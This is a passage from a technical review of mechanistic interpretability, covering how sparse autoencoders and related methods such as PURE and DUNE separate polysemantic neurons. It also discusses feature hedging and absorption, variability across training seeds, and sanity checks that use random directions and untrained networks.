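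The method has to treat positive and negative activations separately because latents with a ReLU can't be negative. Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries therefore often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. They consider this a waste of latents and adopt a rule called AbsTopK, which selects latents by absolute value and lets them be negative.

This saves a latent when the two directions are the poles of one feature, such as hot and cold. If they represent unrelated features, such as cats and cars, the rule can merge them into a single latent that is positive for one and negative for the other, which reproduces the polysemantic neuron. Principal component analysis would merge them in the same way. The sign still distinguishes the two, so a researcher who looked at positive and negative examples separately would notice both. Determining whether opposite directions belong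 together requires looking at the inputs as well as the activations.

### The same sign on one neuron

If both features have the same sign, then h = f₁ + f₂, and a cat alone gives the same activation as a car alone. An autoencoder calculates its latents from h, so it gives both inputs the same latents. If no other neuron in the layer distinguishes the features, no dictionary fitted to that layer can separate them, however large it is.

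One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, but its layer has many other neurons. If some of them respond to cats and not to cars, the two feature directions differ, and an autoencoder trained on the whole layer may be able to separate them.

Context can also provide the missing information, as *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests. Suppose that s is the shared neuron and that a second neuron, c, is 1 in animal scenes and 0 in street scenes. A cat then gives (s, c) = (1, 1), a car gives (1, 0), and an animal scene without a cat gives (0, 1). Three latents separate them:

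- cat: ReLU(s + c − 1)
- car: ReLU(s − c)
- animal scene without a cat: ReLU(c − s)

The L1 penalty favours this solution because it represents a cat with one latent in the direction (1, 1). That vector has length 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41, compared with 2 for separate s and c latents. An autoencoder can therefore separate two features with the same sign if it has enough latents and the same layer carries the context.

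If the layer carries no such trace, researchers can examine the separate contributions from the preceding layer that activated the neuron. For a cat, these might come from detectors of whiskers and fur, and for a car, from detectors of wheels and windows. The contributions can differ even when their totals are equal.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) separated the features of neurons in ResNet image classifiers, including one that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much each neuron in the preceding layer contributed to its activation. They then sorted the images into two clusters according to these contributions. Each cluster defines a "virtual" neuron, and new images go to the closest cluster.

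Dreyer and colleagues measured the clusters with CLIP and found them more distinct than those from an earlier method that sorts images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. Their explanation is that a layer's activations reflect everything in an image, while the contributions reflect only what affects the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images could produce very different layer activations because some also contained airplanes or boats.

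The procedure returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even when the neuron is monosemantic, and uses only the strongest activations, so it doesn't show how many features a neuron has. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) also clusters a neuron's examples, using vectors derived from the model's internal representations and weights.

The virtual neurons in *PURE* exist only in the analysis. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns the clusters into actual units by dividing a neuron's incoming weights among several subunits. If an input matters mainly to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the input's whole weight. If no cluster or group of clusters clearly dominates, all subunits get an equal part. The parts always add up to the original weight, so the subunits sum exactly to the neuron's original value before any nonlinearity, and the network's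 output does not change.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this on a layer of DINOv2, an image model. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are, and predictability measures how well a description of one concept predicts the unit's activations across all images. Accuracy is the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly from the rebuilt activations. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

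| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Top-k autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7 |
| *DUNE* | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

The comparison with autoencoders is not entirely equal, because the subunits read the 3,072 numbers that enter the layer and the autoencoders read only the 768 that leave it. The layer may lose information that distinguishes two features, which would give *DUNE* an advantage. But the transcoder also reads the 3,072 inputs and did no better than the original neurons on coherence, so access to those inputs can't fully explain the difference.

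*DUNE* has limitations too. It treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept, and most subunits are active to some degree on every input. It also relies on differences in the preceding layer, so if the two features produce the same activations there, one would have to look at earlier layers.

Methods of this kind explain why a neuron is active, but the neuron passes only the sum of the contributions to later layers. Unless other neurons carry the distinction, the rest of the network can't distinguish cats from cars. A "cat" subunit can therefore have a clear meaning even if the layer doesn't represent cats separately.

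### Clear latents without superposition

An autoencoder can turn polysemantic neurons into clear latents when there are rotated features or benign collisions, and neither case requires more features than dimensions. The recovery proofs do not require this either. Chen and colleagues concentrate on the case in which features outnumber dimensions, but their general setup does not depend on it. Clear latents suggest that the dictionary describes the activations better than the neurons' axes do, but they do not establish why the neurons respond to several features.

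Finding that clear latents outnumber the layer's dimensions would be stronger evidence of superposition, but this can also happen without it. For example, if m features at right angles can each be positive or negative, a ReLU autoencoder needs 2m latents, one for each sign of each feature.

The other way involves combinations. Take two features that have a dimension each, and suppose again that each is independently present with probability p, always at strength 1. Instead of one latent per feature, an autoencoder can use three:

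- first feature only: ReLU(f₁ − f₂)
- second feature only: ReLU(f₂ − f₁)
- both features: ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

The third latent has a direction halfway between the other two and adds a vector of length 1.41 when it is active. The three latents rebuild every input exactly, and their average L1 cost, leaving out the factor λ, is

2p(1 − p) + 1.41p².

With one latent per feature, the penalty would be 2p. At p = 0.1, that is 0.200, compared with 0.194 for three latents, so the penalty slightly favours three. Each of the three has a clear description, such as "a cat without a car", but the layer represents only two features in two dimensions.

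Just 5,000 features at right angles can form about 12.5 million pairs. The largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents, of which 65% were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million active. It would be surprising if these were all combinations of a few thousand features, but their number alone does not rule this out. Shi and colleagues cite a similar warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, that 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

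To establish superposition, researchers would have to show that the layer represents more than m distinct features and that a decoder can read each one accurately. The three latents in the example would fail this test because they are different combinations of the same two features. The test is harder to apply to a language model, since researchers would first have to decide which latents are distinct features.

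### Whether the cause matters for the tool

Lecomte and colleagues suggest in *Incidental polysemanticity* that tools effective against one type of polysemanticity might not work against the other. They mention that tools relying on linear structure may work less well when nonlinearities are present.

How well a sparse autoencoder recovers features depends more on how they are arranged than on what caused the arrangement. An autoencoder with a ReLU can separate an antipodal pair, two features represented in opposite directions, whether the pair results from chance or from a shortage of dimensions. A linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of activations, does poorly in both cases. A dictionary's success is therefore weak evidence about why the features share a neuron.

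The suggestion is more convincing for methods that change the network itself. As Lecomte and colleagues point out, widening the network can end superposition once it has one neuron per feature, but for n features it removes accidental sharing only at roughly n² neurons.

But researchers who only want to read the features can widen the dictionary instead of the network. Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000 features, which share neurons only because of benign collisions. Separating them by widening the layer would take about 25 million neurons, but an autoencoder could do it with 10,000 latents if each latent ended up with a single feature. Training might not produce this result, because the autoencoder also starts from random weights and often has an L1 penalty, which together lead to accidental sharing in the toy network.

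## Shared latents inside the dictionary itself

If random starting weights and pressure towards sparse activity can put two features on one neuron in the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues, they might also put two on one latent in an autoencoder. Features could also share a latent if the autoencoder has fewer latents than the layer has features, because it then can't give each feature its own.

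### How far the collision argument carries over

The process begins as it does in the toy network. Before training, each latent reads the layer along a random direction, so every feature weakly activates many latents. Training strengthens the latents that help rebuild a feature, and an L1 penalty again removes the weaker responses. One latent may happen to be the best early match for two unrelated features.

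Latents have a ReLU and can't be negative. This rules out benign collisions, so the estimate of n²/4m shared neurons doesn't apply to latents. Two features can share a latent only if both activate it positively, which in the toy network would be a malign collision.

Training can also get stuck because autoencoders use separate weights for reading and writing. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two features at right angles, two latents and one feature per input. The first latent activates at 1 for either feature and writes (0.5, 0.5). The second never fires, so it gets no gradient. Each feature then has a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 1, whereas a separate latent for each feature would give no error. Changing only the first latent's reading weights or only its writing weights doesn't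 reduce the error.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. If there are at least as many latents as features, such a point exists for every grouping of the features that an encoder can produce, provided that some group has more than one member. But these points need not be traps. In the example, we can turn the first latent's reading and writing directions together until it represents only one feature and the other feature has no latent, and the total error stays at 1 throughout. The error therefore comes from the silent latent rather than from the mixing. An L1 penalty even favours the single-feature latent, since it adds λ for that latent and 1.41λ for the mixed one.

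Restarting silent latents during training should help in such cases. Tang and colleagues tried this in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss. This suggests that silent latents had limited the autoencoder's performance, but not that the active ones were shared.

A top-k autoencoder can share a latent at no cost at all. Take two features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, and let the latents be

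- first latent: f₁ + f₂, which writes w₁
- second latent: f₂, which writes w₂ − w₁

The outputs of the two latents add up to f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, so the reconstruction is exact for every input, even though the first latent responds to both features. If k allows both latents to be active, this arrangement has the same loss as separate latents, and the random start can determine which one training produces. This is the closest counterpart to a benign collision. The arrangement requires inputs with fewer features than k, since the second feature uses two latents even when it appears alone. An L1 penalty discourages it, because the penalty for the second feature alone would be 2.41λ instead of λ.

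Each input to the toy network also contains only one feature, whereas a layer's activations usually contain many, some of which regularly occur together. This co-occurrence encourages an autoencoder to merge those features, an effect the collision model leaves out.

### When merging features lowers the loss

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this reason with three quantities. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared error. They measure polysemanticity as 1 minus a latent's largest squared cosine with any feature direction, averaged over the latents.

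Their most general theorem needs no assumptions about the features. For a given distortion, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest achievable rate, because it leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the rate may stay the same.

To show when there is a real cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that feature directions are perpendicular, that each feature is either off or on at strength 1, that the autoencoder has no biases, and that each latent reads and writes plain sums of feature directions. For an autoencoder whose latents each stand for one feature, it then follows that

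rate + distortion = average number of features present.

An active latent that stands for two features can remove two units of error rather than one. If the best autoencoder with at most k active latents is polysemantic, and no monosemantic one does as well within that limit, then a monosemantic autoencoder can match its error only by using more than k active latents on average.

Because the feature directions are perpendicular, the layer must have at least as many dimensions as features. The theorem therefore describes a network without superposition, yet an autoencoder trained on such a network may still do best by mixing features that the network represents separately.

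The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, and two latents that can both be active. The dictionary can represent B and C and ignore A. Or it can give C its own latent and have the other fire only when A and B are both present and write both directions. The merged latent gives a lower error if A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A. Suppose A is present in 8% of inputs, B in 10% and both in 6%. Ignoring A gives an error of 0.08. The merged latent gives an error of 0.06, because it misses A alone in 2% of inputs and B alone in 4%.

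Mencattini and colleagues stress that what matters is how often features occur together, and that the features need not be correlated. This is true of features present in most inputs. But the condition in the example requires more than half of the inputs with B to also contain A, so if A is rare, the two must be strongly correlated.

In their main test on artificial data, the researchers trained top-k autoencoders on 20 features in six dimensions, varying k and the penalty on mixed latents. Tightening the limit on any one of the three quantities made the others worse. The theorem assumes perpendicular feature directions, which 20 features can't have in six dimensions, so the test extends the pattern beyond the theorem's assumptions but doesn't check the theorem itself. In a smaller run with four features and three latents, the latents started out almost monosemantic and became mixed as training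 reduced the error. Sharing arose in that run because it lowered the loss, which is also the capacity account's explanation for sharing in neurons.

### Hedging and absorption

Researchers distinguish two ways in which an autoencoder mixes features that occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe the mixing that happens when an autoencoder has too few latents. In one experiment, an autoencoder with a single latent has to represent two perpendicular features, the second of which appears only when the first does. We can think of them as "US city" and "Detroit". "US city" is present in 25% of inputs, and "Detroit" in a fifth of those.

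Let θ be the angle between the latent's direction and that of the general feature. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction and has no bias, the average squared error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ).

A latent that represents only the general feature has θ = 0 and an error of 0.050. The lowest error, 0.038, occurs at about 13 degrees, where the specific feature's component is 0.24 times that of the general one. Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about a quarter in the trained autoencoder. They call this hedging because the latent represents two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging in this case, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would.

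To look for hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 latents to autoencoders already trained on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old writing directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. With 65,536 latents, it was much smaller but still greater than for random directions.

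Absorption happens when there are enough latents for both features. With one latent for "US city" and one for "Detroit", an input about Detroit activates both, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. The autoencoder can instead leave the city latent inactive for Detroit and use the Detroit latent to represent the sum of both directions. That sum has a length of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still exact. A limit on the number of active latents creates the same incentive, because the input now needs one active latent rather than two. The city latent then seems to represent US cities but has unexplained gaps, such as Detroit.

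Hedging lowers reconstruction error when the autoencoder has few latents, while absorption reduces the number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues conclude that hedging is worse in narrower autoencoders and absorption is worse in wider ones.

Hedging and absorption both combine features that occur together. A merged latent writes both features' directions at once, so it is accurate only when both are present, whereas antipodal pairs work best for features that rarely occur together. For two equally common features that never occur together, a mixed latent has no advantage over a latent for one of them, as the example from Tang and colleagues shows. A latent that fires for both cats and cars would therefore be hard to explain by hedging or absorption, and chance would be a better explanation.

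### Different runs find different latents

If chance affects which features a latent represents, autoencoders trained from different random starts should differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in another and counted it as shared if the pair's reading directions and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

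Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear descriptions, so a single run misses features that a researcher would consider meaningful. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, and those that fired least often in only one. Longer training increased the overlap between runs.

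These differences show that chance influences what an autoencoder learns, but not that its latents are polysemantic. Two runs could learn different features from a larger set, each with its own latent, or they could divide the same activations in different ways. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss.

In their comparison of training methods, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than top-k ones, and raising k reduced the agreement further. We would expect this if top-k training often allows several arrangements with the same loss, as in the example where sharing did not increase the loss. But other explanations are possible, and agreement across seeds does not prove that the autoencoders are accurate.

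An autoencoder can fail to recover features even when it has as many latents as there are features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. Each input contained 20 features on average. When all features were equally common, an ordinary top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, which applies the top-k limit to a whole batch of inputs, recovered three features.

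When some features were much more common than others, the top-k autoencoder found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The features were independent and there were enough latents for all of them, so correlated features or too few latents can't explain the failures. The top-k result in the easier case also shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features. The other designs failed because of how they were trained, though the experiment doesn't show whether their latents mixed features in pairs or in a more complicated way.

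### Latents that ignore a word's meaning

Some autoencoder latents respond to a word in two unrelated senses. Ait Hou and Hwa, who found that word forms account for part of the apparent mixing in neurons, repeated their analysis on existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They looked at latents that fired regularly for a word such as "bank" and checked whether activations differed between its two senses. Between 18% and 36% of these latents, depending on the layer and model, responded about equally to both.

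This percentage covers only latents active on words with several senses, so it doesn't measure what share of all latents is polysemantic. A latent can also respond equally to two senses of a word without blending two concepts. For example, a latent that detects nouns should respond equally to both senses of "bank". One GPT-2 latent did not distinguish between the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". It fired on 47.5% of all inputs, which suggests that it represents something very general. Its automatic description was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

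In GPT-2, increasing the number of latents from about 32,000 to 128,000 raised the proportion from 24% to 26% in layer 5 and from 18% to 22% in layer 8. If these latents responded to both senses because there were too few latents to separate them, we would expect the proportion to fall.

In other cases, a larger autoencoder does separate the meanings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an autoencoder with 4,096 latents in which one latent fires for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents has separate latents for these subjects.

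### Controls with random directions and untrained networks

Researchers usually can't compare latents with a network's true features, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores require well-chosen directions. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B but kept every writing direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table compares these constrained autoencoders with fully trained ones that also use about 160 active latents per input.

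| Score | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second score, a language model describes each latent from example texts, and a second model uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. Random guessing would score 0.50.

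The constraint still allows a direction to align partly with a feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature's direction that is perpendicular to that starting value. By comparison, two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constrained directions have practically no chance of coinciding with a given feature's direction, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. Training could also freely change the reading weights, which determine when a latent fires.

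In a stricter version, the writing directions were completely fixed, chosen at random to match the overall spread of the activations. The autoencoder then explained only 57% of the variance and scored 0.55 on changing facts, but it still scored 0.69 on detecting a concept. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Full training gave significantly better reconstruction than the fixed and constrained versions in all 30 comparisons, better detection in 21 and better editing in 20. Learned directions therefore matter, but a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

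Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the network instead of the autoencoder, fitting autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights and scoring descriptions of the latents. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models, although the gap was larger for small models. When every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance. The interpretable latents therefore seem to come from regularities in the text that even a random network preserves.

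The latents did differ in what they represented. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features.

The random control network also has far more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' vectors must overlap. An autoencoder can still find many of these vectors, even though no training has arranged them to lower a loss. Finding clear latents that outnumber the dimensions would therefore not show that a network learned to compress its features.

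The scores may not measure polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common scores on existing autoencoders for Gemma. According to their theory, an autoencoder with fewer active latents and a lower error should tend to be more polysemantic. No score clearly followed this pattern, and the accuracy of descriptions changed in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons between top-k autoencoders. However, the theory concerns the best possible autoencoder at each setting, and trained ones may fall short of it, so a score could fail this test and still measure polysemanticity correctly.

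### Why counting latents doesn't count features

Researchers choose the number of latents in an autoencoder before training, so that number is a poor estimate of how many features the network has. Hedging hides features that have no latent of their own, which lowers the count, while latents that stand for combinations of features or for parts of one feature raise it. Repeating the training adds still more latents. The nine autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M contain about 100,000 latents that appear in only one run.

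Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders overlap less between runs. This conflicts with the assumption needed to estimate the total number of features from the overlap, as biologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. The estimate assumes that each run picks M latents at random from a fixed list of N features, so that two runs share a fraction M/N of their latents. An overlap of 30% with 131,072 latents would then imply about 437,000 features, but larger autoencoders would also overlap more.

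Counting only latents that reappear is more promising. Peng and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed features, and prove that a good autoencoder recovers the most common features first if it allows the right number of active latents. A feature is certain to be recovered if its frequency is sufficiently high compared with the combined frequency of all features outside the M most common. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

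They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions found with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. This is compatible with the differences between seeds, since small autoencoders contain mostly common features and the least stable latents are rare. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

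The same experiments suggest that some splitting is avoidable. As the number of latents grew, a general feature for whether a text begins with the letter "a" became harder to find, then easier again in the largest autoencoders. When the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest, the feature no longer became harder to find. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting that others have attributed to the number of latents.

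Even the stable directions don't establish that there are more features than dimensions. With a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one model has about 2,970 stable directions in 3,072 dimensions, and the other has about 2,840 in 4,096 dimensions. A larger stable set could exceed the number of dimensions, but researchers would still have to show that its members are distinct features and check that they don't also appear in an untrained network.
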